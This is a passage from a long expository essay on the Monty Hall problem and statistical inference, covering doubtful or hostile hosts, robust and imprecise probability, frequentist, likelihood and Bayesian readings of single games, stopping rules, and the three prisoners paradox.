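The same thing happens with two possible hosts, one who opens Door 3 whenever he can and one who opens Door 2 whenever he can. Let each host play 300 games, with the car behind each door 100 times. The first opens Door 3 in 200 games, and switching wins 100 of them. The second opens Door 3 in 100 games, and switching wins them all. Switching therefore wins 200 of the 300 games in which Door 3 is open, or 2/3. Simply averaging the two hosts' success rates of 1/2 and 1 would give 3/4, which is too high because the first host accounts for twice as many of these games as the second.

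We can also tell that 0.693 is wrong because switching wins exactly two-thirds of all games, whatever *q* is. By symmetry, the same method gives 0.693 when the host opens Door 2, which would mean that switching wins 69.3 per cent of all games.

According to Gill, nobody noticed the error for about 20 years, until two Wikipedia editors did. Hogbin and Nijdam's *Letter to the Editor* (2010) corrected it in *The American Statistician*, which had published the original paper, and Morgan and his colleagues acknowledged the mistake. In *The Three Doors Problem* (2010), Gill complained of an "incorrect theorem" in the peer-reviewed literature. The numerical difference is small and does not affect the decision to switch, but the wrong figure suggested that a contestant who knows nothing about the host's preference should give an answer other than 2/3. Hogbin also points out that Morgan and his colleagues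 had criticised others for not using the number of the opened door, but did not use it themselves.

The argument over how to interpret the puzzle continued after the correction. Hogbin thinks Morgan and his colleagues were inconsistent to give each door an equal prior probability of hiding the car while leaving the host's preference open, since a contestant would know nothing about either. He concludes that the puzzle was simple all along. Nijdam, who signed the letter with him, disagrees. He argues in a comment on the same page that the simple solution gives the average success rate of contestants who switch, but does not solve the problem for a contestant who decides after the host has opened a door.

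### A host who may have forgotten

The contestant may also not know whether the host knows where the car is. Let *w* be the probability that he is the informed host who tosses a coin when he has a choice, and 1 − *w* the probability that he is the forgetful host. If the car is behind Door 1, either host opens Door 3 and shows a goat with probability 1/2. If it is behind Door 2, the informed host does so with probability 1 and the forgetful host with probability 1/2. The integrated likelihoods are:

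- Door 1: *w* × 1/2 + (1 − *w*) × 1/2 = 1/2
- Door 2: *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 1/2 = (1 + *w*)/2

The likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 1 + *w*, where *w* is the probability that the host knows where the car is. If the contestant thinks the host is as likely to know as not, *w* is 1/2 and the ratio is 1.5. With equal priors for the doors, the car is then behind Door 2 with probability 0.6. Switching is better if there is any chance that the host knows, even if he has probably forgotten.

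The goat is also evidence about the host. An informed host always reveals a goat. With equal priors for the doors, a forgetful host reveals a goat in only two-thirds of games and the car in the rest. Seeing a goat therefore favours the informed host by 3 to 2, which raises a probability of 1/2 that he knows to 0.6. This gives another way to calculate the chance of winning by switching: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. A contestant who kept the original probability of 1/2 for each type of host would get about 0.583, making the same mistake as Morgan and his colleagues.

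The ratio of 3 to 2 depends on the priors for the doors. If the car is behind Door 1, the two hosts were equally likely to open Door 3 and show a goat, so the event is no evidence of which host it is. If the car is behind Door 2, the informed host was twice as likely to do so. The car's location is a nuisance parameter when inferring whether the host knew. A single goat is weak evidence in any case, but if the same host shows a goat in ten games in a row, the ratio grows to about 58 to 1. If he ever reveals the car, he cannot be an informed host.

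### A host who may be hostile

So far, doubts about the host have weakened the case for switching without reversing it. A hostile host, who offers a switch only when the first pick is right, can reverse it. Monty Hall played this way at his dining table. In *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem*, Enßlin and Westerkamp (2018) ask what a contestant should do if the host may be either hostile or the standard informed host.

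Let *h* be the probability, before the game, that the host is hostile. If the car is behind Door 1, both types of host offer a switch, and each opens Door 3 with probability 1/2, assuming he chooses evenly between Doors 2 and 3. If the car is behind Door 2, the standard host opens Door 3, but the hostile host opens Door 1 and ends the game. The likelihoods of Doors 1 and 2 are therefore 1/2 and 1 − *h*, and their ratio is 2(1 − *h*) in favour of Door 2. With equal priors, switching is better when *h* is below 1/2 and worse when it is above.

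| Probability that the host is hostile, before the game | The same probability after the offer | Chance of winning by switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/10 | 3/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column is lower than the first because the standard host always makes the offer and the hostile host makes it in only a third of games, so the offer is evidence that the host is not hostile. Enßlin and Westerkamp warn against taking too much comfort from this. A contestant who began with even chances and now thinks the host is probably standard still has no reason to switch. The threshold for the probability that the host is hostile is 1/2 before the game and 1/4 after the offer.

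Enßlin and Westerkamp suggest that a real host would keep *h* near 1/2, since that makes the decision hardest and the show most exciting. On this account, people who say the chances are even may be anticipating such a host. The paper is partly meant to entertain, and this explanation fits poorly with Wilcox's experiment, in which nearly all the untrained people who knew how the standard host would behave still did not favour the other closed door.

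Watching earlier shows may not be enough to estimate *h*. Enßlin and Westerkamp describe a host who knows in advance whether each contestant will switch if given the chance. He makes the offer to everyone who will stay. If a contestant will switch, he makes the offer only when switching would lose. If 80 per cent of contestants stay, he makes the offer in about 87 per cent of games, and two-thirds of those who stay discover afterwards that they would have won by switching. Anyone who studied this record would probably decide to switch, but nobody who switches wins.

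### Planning for the least favourable host

Weights for *w* and *h* are hard to justify. The profile likelihood doesn't need them, but it is a poor substitute. The table shows the ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 for the three kinds of doubt about the host.

| What the contestant doubts | Profile ratio | Integrated ratio | Range of ratios under the possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which door an informed host prefers | 1 | 2, with symmetric weights | 1 upwards, without limit |
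| Whether the host is informed or forgetful | 2 | 1 + *w* | 1 to 2 |
| Whether the host is standard or hostile | 2 | 2(1 − *h*) | 0 to 2 |

In the last two rows, Door 1 has the same likelihood with either host, so the profile ratio uses the host that gives Door 2 its highest likelihood. A contestant who followed this ratio would switch even if nearly certain that the host was hostile. The range of likelihood ratios is more useful. In the first two rows it never falls below 1, so a contestant with equal priors can switch without weighting the possible hosts. In the third row it includes values above and below 1, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to switch.

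*Imprecise probability* uses a range of this kind in place of a single number. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) applies it to an informed host whose preference could be anything. The paper's program calculates the lowest and highest chances of winning by switching, and over all games both are exactly 2/3. Once the host has opened a door, whichever one it is, that exact figure widens to a range from 1/2 to 1.

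Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single set of probabilities that is safe to use whatever the host's rule. They treat the problem as a game in which the car is equally likely to be behind each door and the host may choose between goats however he likes. The contestant sees which door the host opens and states a probability for each location. A *loss function* penalises inaccurate probabilities, and the contestant tries to minimise the average loss under the worst rule the host could have.

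One such penalty is the *Brier loss*, the sum over the doors of the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for the door with the car and 0 for the others. A contestant who always states 1/3 for the first pick and 2/3 for the other closed door has a loss of 8/9 if the first pick is right and 2/9 if it is wrong, whichever door the host opens. The average is therefore (8/9 + 2/9 + 2/9)/3 = 4/9 for every value of *q*.

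A contestant takes a bigger risk by assuming that the host is Lazy Monty, who opens Door 3 whenever he can. This contestant gives Doors 1 and 2 even chances when Door 3 opens, and is certain the car is behind Door 3 when Door 2 opens. If the assumption is right, the average loss is only 1/3. If the host instead opens Door 2 whenever he can, the average loss is 5/6, mostly because the contestant rules out Door 1 in games where the car is there.

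With the Brier loss, the hardest host to play against is the one who tosses a coin. Under his rule, the first pick is equally likely to be right whichever door he opens. Van Ommen and colleagues call this condition *reverse coarsening at random*. It swaps the roles of report and location in CAR, so that a location must be equally probable after every report compatible with it. The first pick's probability must average 1/3 over the doors the host might open, so it must be 1/3 after each of them.

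The method also works outside the game show. Suppose someone throws a fair die and can report only "1 to 4" or "3 to 6", and you hear "1 to 4". Of these four numbers, only 3 and 4 could also have led to the other report. Suppose also that you do not know how the speaker chooses, and that your stated probabilities are judged by *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability stated for the true result. The safest probabilities are then 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, whereas naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers 1/4.

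In the three-door game, the answer of 1/3 and 2/3 is the same under logarithmic and Brier loss. In other games, the safest probability can depend on which loss is used. Van Ommen and colleagues consider a variant that amounts to splitting Door 3 into two doors, each with a prior of 1/6, so that the host opens either Door 2 or both new doors. When he opens the new doors, the safest probability for the first pick is 1/3 under logarithmic loss but about 0.38 under Brier loss.

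Van Ommen and colleagues argue that a contestant can plan for the worst host without believing that the host is an opponent. The worst case gives a limit on the average loss when there is no good reason to assume a particular rule. A Bayesian might object that this is too pessimistic, and the researchers agree that people who pass on information rarely try to make it as useless as possible. A newspaper may want to increase its sales, for example, and a company may want to look successful. But in the Monty Hall problem, the method leads to the even choice by the host that many Bayesians would assume anyway.

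The limit holds only for the rules that the game allows the host, and a hostile host breaks them by not always offering a switch. If the contestant has no idea how likely the host is to be hostile, the safest plan depends on whether it is chosen before the game or after the offer. Before the game, always staying guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning, while always switching guarantees no chance at all. Enßlin and Westerkamp defend staying for this reason. After the offer, tossing a coin between the two closed doors guarantees an even chance, because one of them hides the car. Staying then guarantees only 1/3, since the host may be the standard one. But a contestant who plans from the start to toss a coin wins only one game in six against a hostile host, who makes an offer in only one-third of games.

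### Are the usual assumptions realistic?

Clive Rix of the University of Leicester thinks contestants have good reason to suspect the host. In *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong* (2015), he accepts that the host will open some door and that the car is equally likely to be anywhere. He also doesn't mind if the host prefers one goat to another, since switching still does no harm. But he sees no reason to assume that the host will never open the contestant's door or the door with the car. A host who is running out of time, or has given away too many cars lately, might open the contestant's door and end the game. The host also has to entertain audiences, who enjoy watching someone give up a winning door.

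Rix doubts that ordinary probability theory applies to a host who decides for his own reasons. This is a problem for a frequentist, who would need a record of how often the host makes hostile offers, but Monty Hall never played this game on his show. It is less of a problem for a contestant who treats *h* as a degree of belief, though the result is only as good as the contestant's judgement of the host.

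Rix advises contestants to look the host in the eye and switch unless they think he is trying to con them, adding that the host may want to give them another chance. We can include this possibility by letting *k* be the probability of a kind host, who makes the offer only when the first pick is wrong. Door 1's likelihood is then (1 − *k*)/2 and Door 2's is 1 − *h*, so the likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 2(1 − *h*)/(1 − *k*). If the contestant thinks a kind host and a hostile host are equally probable, the ratio is 2, as in the standard game.

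A contestant who sees no sign of kindness should be more cautious than Rix's advice suggests. Suppose the contestant thinks, after hearing the offer, that there is a 30 per cent chance the host is hostile and a 70 per cent chance he is standard. The first pick is then right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.53, so the contestant should stay even though the host is probably standard.

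## Success over repeated games and reasoning about a single game

Most of the calculations so far have needed weights for the doors, the host, or both. A frequentist can avoid them by asking how often a strategy would win if the car were always behind one particular door, then doing the same for the other two. Suppose again that the host knows where the car is and always offers the switch.

### What a contestant can guarantee without a prior

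The table gives the success rates of four strategies for each location of the car.

| Car's location | Always pick Door 1, switch | Always pick Door 1, stay | Pick at random, switch | Pick at random, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A contestant who always picks Door 1 and then switches loses every game if the producers always put the car behind Door 1, and wins every game if they always put it behind Door 2 or always behind Door 3. The probability of winning is therefore 0, 1 or 1, depending on the door, and a frequentist without a prior for the car's location has no grounds for averaging these values to get 2/3.

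Wherever the car is, a contestant who throws a fair die to choose the first door is right 1/3 of the time, so switching succeeds 2/3 of the time. The randomness comes from the contestant's die and not from the producers, whose habits the contestant does not know. Gill calls this the only solution that needs no prior knowledge, because it relies on "prior action" instead.

Gill also proves that no strategy can guarantee more. He treats the puzzle as a game between a contestant who wants to win the car and a host who hides it and wants to keep it. A *minimax* strategy makes a player's worst case as good as possible. The contestant does this by picking a door at random and then switching, and the host does it by hiding the car at random and tossing a coin when he can open either of two doors.

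The first half of the proof is in the table, which shows that a contestant who picks at random and switches wins with probability 2/3, whatever the host does within the rules. The second half is that the host can prevent anything better by using his minimax strategy. The first pick is then right with probability 1/3, however the contestant makes it, and whichever door the host opens, switching wins with probability 2/3 and staying with 1/3. A contestant who sometimes stays, or who switches only when Door 3 opens, gets an average of these two figures, which cannot be more than 2/3.

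The host doesn't need the coin. Gill notes that the second half also follows from his Proposition 2, which assumes nothing about how the host chooses between two goats. So hiding the car at random is enough to hold the contestant to 2/3, even if everyone knows that the host prefers Door 3.

The guarantee applies only to a plan made before the first pick. Gill suggests rewording the puzzle to begin "You are going to be on a game show", so that the contestant still has both decisions to make. Someone who has already picked Door 1 because it is a lucky number can no longer use the die.

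### Which games count

Gill mentions that pigeons become very good at winning this game by choosing and seeing the results. A player who learns this way needs to look at the right games, and with the forgetful host there is more than one way to choose them. The table shows 600 games in which the contestant picks at random, and the numbers are the same wherever the car is.

| First pick | Games | Host reveals the car and cancels | Staying wins | Switching wins |
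|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Switching wins a third of all games, staying wins a third, and the host cancels the rest. Each strategy wins half of the 400 games that go ahead. The contestant's chance of winning the car with either strategy is therefore 1/3 before the show and 1/2 after the host has shown a goat. Both figures are correct, but a frequentist who gives only one has to say which games it describes.

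Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, trace it to John Venn, who wrote in 1876 that any single event belongs to an indefinite number of classes. With the forgetful host, switching and staying do equally well in both classes, but it is still easy to make a mistake when combining results. Suppose the car is always behind Door 1. With either host, among the games that go ahead, switching always loses if the contestant picked Door 1 and always wins if the contestant picked Door 2 or Door 3. Averaging 0, 1 and 1 equally gives 2/3, which is right for the informed host but wrong for the forgetful one. With the forgetful host, 200 of the games that go ahead come from picking Door 1 and only 100 from each of the other doors, so the correct average is 1/2.

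### The host's plans for later games

Pawitan thinks likelihood reasoning has an advantage because it applies to a single game whatever the host plans to do later, whereas a non-Bayesian cannot say this of the usual argument from probability. Suppose the host deliberately shows a goat tonight but plans to open a door at random in every later game. A contestant who judges switching by how often it will win over the rest of the show's run will get a figure close to 1/2, because the host will choose blindly in nearly all the games that go ahead. But tonight's likelihoods are still 1/2, 1 and 0, and Door 2 is still the maximum likelihood estimate.

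Bayesians don't have this problem either, as Pawitan's wording allows. They multiply the prior odds by tonight's likelihood ratio, and neither depends on what the host will do tomorrow. The host's plans matter only if they are evidence of what he did tonight. A Bayesian contestant who is unsure whether the host remembered the car's location needs to allow for that uncertainty, as in the earlier example where the chance of winning by switching was 0.6, but so does a likelihoodist.

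A frequentist can also reply that we should count hypothetical games rather than the ones the show will broadcast. Levy (2007), in *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities*, describes a version of the frequency view in which a probability is the success rate that *would* result from many games of the same kind. The frequentist then has to decide which games are of the same kind as tonight's.

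The statistician David Cox gave a well-known example in 1958 that helps with this decision. A laboratory tosses a coin to choose which of two instruments will make a measurement. Suppose one has a typical error of 1 unit and the other of 10 units. Averaged over the coin toss, the typical error is about 7 units. But if we know that the coin selected the precise instrument, it would be absurd to report an error of 7 units just because we might have used the other one. *Strong Likelihood Principle* (Vos, 2026) describes the principle Cox drew from this as conditioning on the experiment actually performed.

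If the contestant knows that tonight's host looked up the car's location, games in which the host does not look it up are irrelevant, like the instrument that the laboratory did not use. Always switching after a random pick wins 2/3 of the games in which he does look it up. Cox's principle therefore still allows us to use frequencies, but it leaves open how much to hold fixed. Pawitan and colleagues point out that if we hold all the data fixed, the success rate can only be 0 or 1, depending on the unknown truth, and so is uninformative.

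Pawitan's own table raises the most serious difficulty for his claim. The likelihood of Door 1 is 1/2 because the host would toss a coin if the car were there. According to Pawitan and colleagues, frequentists hold that unique events, such as the next toss of a coin, do not have a probability. If so, neither the 1/2 nor the ratio of 2 has any meaning for tonight's game. A likelihoodist can answer that 1/2 is a *propensity*, a tendency that the coin has on every toss. But the contestant's die has propensities too, so if the 1/2 applies to tonight's game, so does the 2/3 chance that a random pick followed by a switch will win. Likelihood still has the advantage of not needing a prior for the car, but it has that advantage whether there is one game or many.

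### Can a single game have a probability?

Levy thinks that probabilities do apply to single games and that the frequency view has the explanation backwards. Switching wins two-thirds of a long series because it has a 2/3 chance in each game, and that chance comes from what Levy calls the game's "causal structure". This structure includes the number of cars, what the contestant knows and the host's reason for leaving the first door closed. If a gust of wind blew Door 3 open and showed no car, Levy would give the other two doors even chances, since the wind could also have opened the contestant's door.

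Levy also discusses an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam took from Charles Peirce. A player who will play only once can choose between a game with one car behind 100 doors and a game with 99 cars behind 100 doors. Most people would choose the second game, but according to Levy, Putnam argues that this choice is no more rational than choosing the first, because the preference comes from experience of repeated choices and applies only to them. Levy replies that Putnam simply assumes the frequency view. If probability comes from the causal structure of each game, the second game is the better choice even for someone who plays once.

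Sprenger (2010), in *Probability, rational single-case decisions and the Monty Hall Problem*, agrees that probabilities can guide a single decision but finds "causal structure" too vague to explain why. He relies instead on the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says that someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no better information, should believe to the same degree that it will occur. Sprenger admits that real contestants and hosts are not perfect chance devices, but he says the puzzle describes an idealized game, and whether a real show fits it is a separate question. Pawitan's example of a host who tosses a coin has to be defended in the same way.

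Baumann (2008) is more sceptical in *Single-case Probabilities and the Case of Monty Hall*. His main example has two contestants, A and B, who pick doors without knowing each other's choice. The host must open a door that neither of them picked, even if it has the car. If both picked the same door, he follows the standard rules. Suppose A picks Door 1, B picks Door 2, and the host opens Door 3, which is empty. By Baumann's count, A should give Door 2 a probability of 4/7 and B should give it 3/7. He argues that such probabilities make no sense in a single game, because A and B disagree even though they share all the relevant information. Levy replies that both should say 1/2. Sprenger replies that A and B have different information, because each knows only one pick.

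The likelihoods support Sprenger. Suppose B is equally likely to pick any door and the host tosses a coin when he has a choice. For A, who picked Door 1, the probability that the host opens Door 3 and it is empty is:

- 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2 if the car is behind Door 1, where the two terms are for B picking Door 1 and Door 2
- 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 if the car is behind Door 2, with the same two terms

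The likelihood ratio is 4 to 3 in favour of Door 2, so with equal priors the probability that the car is there is 4/7. Sprenger doubts this figure, but it is correct under these assumptions. Someone who knew both picks would know that the host had to open Door 3 wherever the car was, and so would give Doors 1 and 2 even chances, as Levy does. Each of the three answers is right for someone with different information, so their disagreement doesn't show that single games lack probabilities.

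### Two reasons to stop watching

The dispute about later games is part of a wider one over whether evidence depends on things that could have happened but did not. Statisticians usually discuss the wider dispute using *stopping rules*, which determine when to stop collecting data.

Suppose a viewer wants to know whether the informed host prefers Door 3 when he has a choice. The viewer watches only games in which the contestant picked Door 1 and the car was behind it. In 12 such games, the host opens Door 3 nine times and Door 2 three times, including the twelfth game. As before, *q* is the probability that he opens Door 3. The viewer may have planned to watch exactly 12 games, or to stop when the host opened Door 2 for the third time.

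Under the first plan, the three openings of Door 2 could have come anywhere among the 12 games, which allows 220 arrangements. Under the second, one of them had to come last, so only the other two could vary, which allows 55. The probabilities of the result are therefore:

- Plan to watch 12 games: 220 × *q*⁹ × (1 − *q*)³
- Plan to stop at the third Door 2: 55 × *q*⁹ × (1 − *q*)³

The first is four times the second for every value of *q*, so the likelihood functions are proportional. The likelihood ratio of *q* = 3/4 to *q* = 1/2 is about 4.8 under either plan. According to the likelihood principle, the viewer has the same evidence about the host under both plans. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, notes that a Bayesian also reaches the same posterior probabilities, because the constant cancels.

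A significance test gives different answers under the two plans. Its *p-value* is the probability, if *q* is 1/2, of a result that points towards Door 3 at least as strongly as the one observed. Under the first plan, this is the probability that Door 3 opens nine or more times in 12 games, which is 299/4096, or 0.073. Under the second, it is the probability that Door 2 opens at most twice in the first 11 games, which is 67/2048, or 0.033. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the viewer has found a significant preference under the second plan but not under the first. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) traces the example, with a coin in place of the host, to a 1976 article by Lindley and Phillips.

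The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends tests in which the viewer's private plan changes what 12 games show about the host, strange as that seems. In *midnight with birnbaum remote virtual happy new year 2021* (2021), she writes that the likelihood principle is behind many criticisms of significance testing, and stresses controlling how often people misinterpret data. On this *error-statistical* view, we should judge evidence partly by how often the method that produced it would mislead us. A viewer determined to find a preference could keep watching until the p-value is small. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that with a fair coin this is certain to work eventually. If we ignore the stopping rule, we can't tell this viewer from an honest one.

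Likelihoodists have a partial answer, because a large likelihood ratio is much harder to obtain by collecting data until one appears. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain that if a hypothesis is true, the probability that a specified rival's likelihood will ever reach *k* times its own is at most 1/*k*, however long data collection continues. For Royall's benchmarks of 8 and 32, the limits are 12.5 per cent and about 3 per cent.

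The limit does not apply if the investigator chooses the rival after seeing the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of up to 500 tosses of a fair coin, stopping a run if the ratio against fairness reached 20. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2 per cent of runs when the rival was specified in advance, within the limit of 5 per cent, but in 22.5 per cent when the rival was the one that best fitted the data at each point. The viewer's ratio of 4.8 has the same weakness, since the rival value of 3/4 is the proportion of times the host opened Door 3.

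The Monty Hall game exceeds the limit in this way. Suppose the contestant picks Door 1, the car is there, and the host tosses a coin to decide which other door to open. If the contestant decides in advance to compare Door 2 with Door 1, the ratio in favour of Door 2 is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which is just within the limit. But contestants usually compare Door 1 with whichever other door the host leaves closed. That ratio is always 2, so the evidence favours the wrong door in every game where the first pick is right. The likelihoods are correct, but Mayo's concern seems justified here, because we can't tell from the ratio alone how the contestant chose the comparison.

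### Is the likelihood principle a theorem?

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts two milder principles must accept the likelihood principle. One, the *conditionality principle*, is close to Cox's point about the instruments. The other, the *sufficiency principle*, allows us to ignore details within one experiment that carry no information about the parameter, such as the order in which the host opened the doors in a fixed set of 12 games. The argument troubled frequentists because many of them accepted both principles but used p-values.

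Mayo argues that the proof fails, and constructs cases that satisfy sufficiency and Cox's version of conditionality but violate the likelihood principle. According to Vos, the statistician Philip Dawid replied that Birnbaum's version of conditionality was different. Cox's version is a rule about which experiment to use in calculations, while Birnbaum's is a claim that two pieces of evidence are equivalent. Dawid therefore holds that the theorem stands. A frequentist can agree and still reject the likelihood principle by accepting only Cox's version.

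Vos instead objects to comparing likelihoods from different experiments at all. He thinks a likelihood belongs to a complete probability distribution for the data, and that a parameter value is only a label for such a distribution. Two experiments may use the same label, *q* = 1/2, for different distributions. Vos compares treating their likelihoods as the same function to treating 50 Canadian dollars as equal to 50 US dollars because the numbers match.

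This doesn't fit the Monty Hall problem very well. Lazy Monty opens Door 3 whether the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2, so both locations lead to the same distribution. If the location were only a label for the host's behaviour, the two doors would be indistinguishable, yet the contestant wants to know which one has the car. The location also means the same thing for every host, unlike "a dollar", which can mean different currencies in different countries.

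### Rubin's conditions

Donald Rubin studied a similar question in 1976, when he asked whether an analyst may ignore the process that makes some data go missing. The answer depends on the kind of inference. He used three conditions:

- The data are *missing at random* if, given the values the analyst has seen, the observed pattern of gaps was equally probable whatever the missing values are.
- The data are *observed at random* if, given the missing values, that pattern was equally probable whatever values the analyst might have seen.
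- The parameters are *distinct* if those that govern the gaps place no restriction on those the analyst wants to know. A Bayesian also needs independent priors for the two.

For likelihood and Bayesian inference, it is enough that the data are missing at random and the parameters are distinct. Inference from sampling distributions, such as a p-value, needs the data to be missing at random and observed at random.

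The viewer's stopping rule shows why these requirements differ. We can treat the games after the twelfth as missing data. If the viewer stopped at the third opening of Door 2, the decision depended only on the 12 games already seen. The data are therefore missing at random, and we can ignore the rule when calculating the likelihood. But they are not observed at random, because the viewer would have stopped at another time if the earlier games had gone differently. Someone who ignores the rule and calculates a p-value as if the number of games had been fixed at 12 gets 0.073 instead of 0.033.

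Likelihood doesn't protect against bias either when data are not missing at random. Suppose the host tosses a coin to choose between Doors 2 and 3, but half the recordings in which he opened Door 2 have disappeared. Of 100 games, 50 recordings of Door 3 and 25 of Door 2 survive, so he seems to open Door 3 two-thirds of the time. Statisticians of any school have to include the losses in the model to estimate his preference.

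Coarsening at random extends the first condition from missing values to partly hidden ones. The forgetful host satisfies it, so a likelihoodist or Bayesian can ignore how he came to reveal the goat. A frequentist who wants a success rate still has to decide whether to count the games the host cancels.

### Confidence about one outcome

Pawitan has since worked on a way for non-Bayesians to express how sure they are about a single case. It starts from the *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated proportion of repetitions, such as 95 per cent. In orthodox theory, the 95 per cent describes the method. Once a study has produced a particular range, such as 3 to 5, the true value is either in it or not, and the theory gives no probability that it is.

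A contestant who picks a door at random and then switches is using a similar method. It selects one door and is right in 2/3 of games, wherever the car is. If the contestant picks Door 1 and the host opens Door 3, the method selects Door 2. Does its success rate entitle the contestant to be two-thirds sure that the car is behind Door 2 in this particular game?

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *Confidence as Likelihood*, argue that confidence is an *extended likelihood*. Ordinary likelihood is for fixed parameters, while extended likelihood also covers unobserved random quantities. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) applies the idea to a quantity that is 1 if a confidence interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. This quantity is already settled but unknown, and its extended likelihood of being 1 equals the confidence level. Whether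 switching will win tonight is likewise settled once the die has fallen, and the extended likelihood would be 2/3 that it will and 1/3 that it won't. Pawitan and Lee call this a confidence, not a probability.

A good long-run success rate is not enough to justify such confidence, as an example from Pawitan and colleagues shows. Each of two measurements is equally likely to be an unknown whole number, one more than it, or one less. The range from the smaller measurement to the larger contains the unknown number in 7/9 of cases. But if the measurements are 3 and 5, the number must be 4, so we should be certain that the range contains it. If both are 3, the chance that the number is 3 is only 1/3. Cases with the same distance between the measurements form a *relevant subset*, a class of cases in which the success rate is always higher, or always lower, than the overall rate, whatever the true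 value.

Pawitan and colleagues use betting to explain why this matters. Suppose you sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if a candidate wins an election, while others are buying the same ticket for 25 cents. Someone can buy from you, sell to them and make 15 cents whoever wins. This riskless profit is called a *Dutch Book*. If you price a bet at 7/9 when the measurements are 3 and 5, better-informed traders will price it at 1, and someone can make the same trade against you. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confidence based on the full likelihood leaves no relevant subset to exploit. Their theorem is for continuous measurements, but we can look for relevant subsets among the doors too.

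The doors are arranged in a circle, so Door 1 comes after Door 3. An informed host opens the door after the contestant's pick whenever he can. The contestant plays 300 games, picking a door at random each time, and the car is always behind the same door.

| Car's position relative to the pick | Games | Host opens | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the pick | 100 | Next door | Loses |
| Behind the next door | 100 | The other door | Wins |
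| Behind the other door | 100 | Next door | Wins |

Switching wins 200 of the 300 games. It wins half of those in which the host opens the next door and all of those in which he does not. These rates are the same wherever the car is, so a contestant who knows the host's habit should not be two-thirds sure that switching wins in either case. The contestant can work out the rates without a prior, because the die makes the three rows equally frequent. If the host tosses a coin instead, there is no relevant subset, and a confidence of 2/3 is still correct.

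Pawitan and Lee's proposal is still disputed. Critics have argued that it uses the wrong extended likelihood and that their result does not justify interpreting confidence as likelihood. *Statistical Inference for Random Unknowns via Modifications of Extended Likelihood* (2023) acknowledges the debate but defends the claim and extends it to predictions. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) objects that a success rate under repeated sampling is purely frequentist and gives no information about one particular interval. The betting argument partly answers this objection, since it concerns a single transaction. However, it assumes a market of well-informed players who already set their prices by objective probabilities, so someone who doubts that single cases have such probabilities has little reason to accept it.

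The proposal also cannot give a confidence of 2/3 to a contestant who picked Door 1 without using a die. For that contestant, switching has a success rate of 0 if the car is behind Door 1 and 1 if it is behind either of the others, so there is no common rate to use as a confidence. This is the position of Pawitan's own contestant, who simply picks a door and knows nothing about where the car is. Without the die, the likelihood ratio is still 2.

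## Three prisoners and who knows which answer

Prisoner A can take B's place only if B takes his, whereas a Monty Hall contestant can switch to Door 2 without displacing anyone. In the paradox, A and B have each asked the guard which of the other two men will die, and both have heard "C". Exactly one of A and B goes free, so an exchange that saves one of them kills the other, even though both answers seem to favour it.

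*Probability and Ambiguity* (2024) points out that moving into another man's cell helps only if the governor's order pardons whoever is in that cell, rather than a named man. Suppose, then, that the order gives a cell number and that A and B may swap cells.

### What one answer is worth

The guard knows who will go free. When a prisoner asks him who will die, he names neither the man asking nor the man who will go free. If that leaves two names, he tosses a coin to choose between them.

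When A asks, the guard says "C" with probability 1/2 if A goes free, 1 if B goes free and 0 if C goes free. These likelihoods are the same as when the informed host opens Door 3, so the answer favours B over A by 2 to 1. If B asks instead, A and B swap roles, so "C" favours A over B by 2 to 1.

With equal priors, A's chance of going free stays at 1/3 after he hears "C", and B's rises to 2/3. In the traditional story A cheers up because he wrongly thinks his own chance has risen to 1/2. He would have a better chance if he could trade places with B.

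A had told the guard that the answer would reveal nothing about his own chances. He was right, but this does not follow from the fact that B or C had to die anyway. Falk (1992) examined several simple rules for predicting when evidence changes a probability, found that none was valid in general, and proposed a criterion that extends the likelihood-ratio principle. For A's own chance, the relevant ratio compares the probability of the guard's answer if A goes free with its probability if A dies. When the priors are equal, both are 1/2, as with the contestant's first pick, so A's chance does not change.

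Shimojo and Ichikawa (1989), in *Intuitive reasoning about probability*, changed the priors so that the guard's answer affects A's chance. In the labels used here, A and C each start with a 1/4 chance of going free and B with 1/2. If A dies, B is twice as likely as C to go free, so the guard says "C" with probability 2/3. Hearing "C" therefore lowers A's chance from 1/4 to 1/5, even though it rules out one of his rivals.

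None of the 19 University of Tokyo students who saw this version answered 1/5 at first. About half said 1/3, mostly because they kept A and B in their original ratio of 1 to 2. The others said 1/4 because they thought the guard's answer was irrelevant. The same reasoning gives the correct answer of 1/3 in the standard problem, another case of what Fallis and Lewis call being right for the wrong reason.

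### Both answers together

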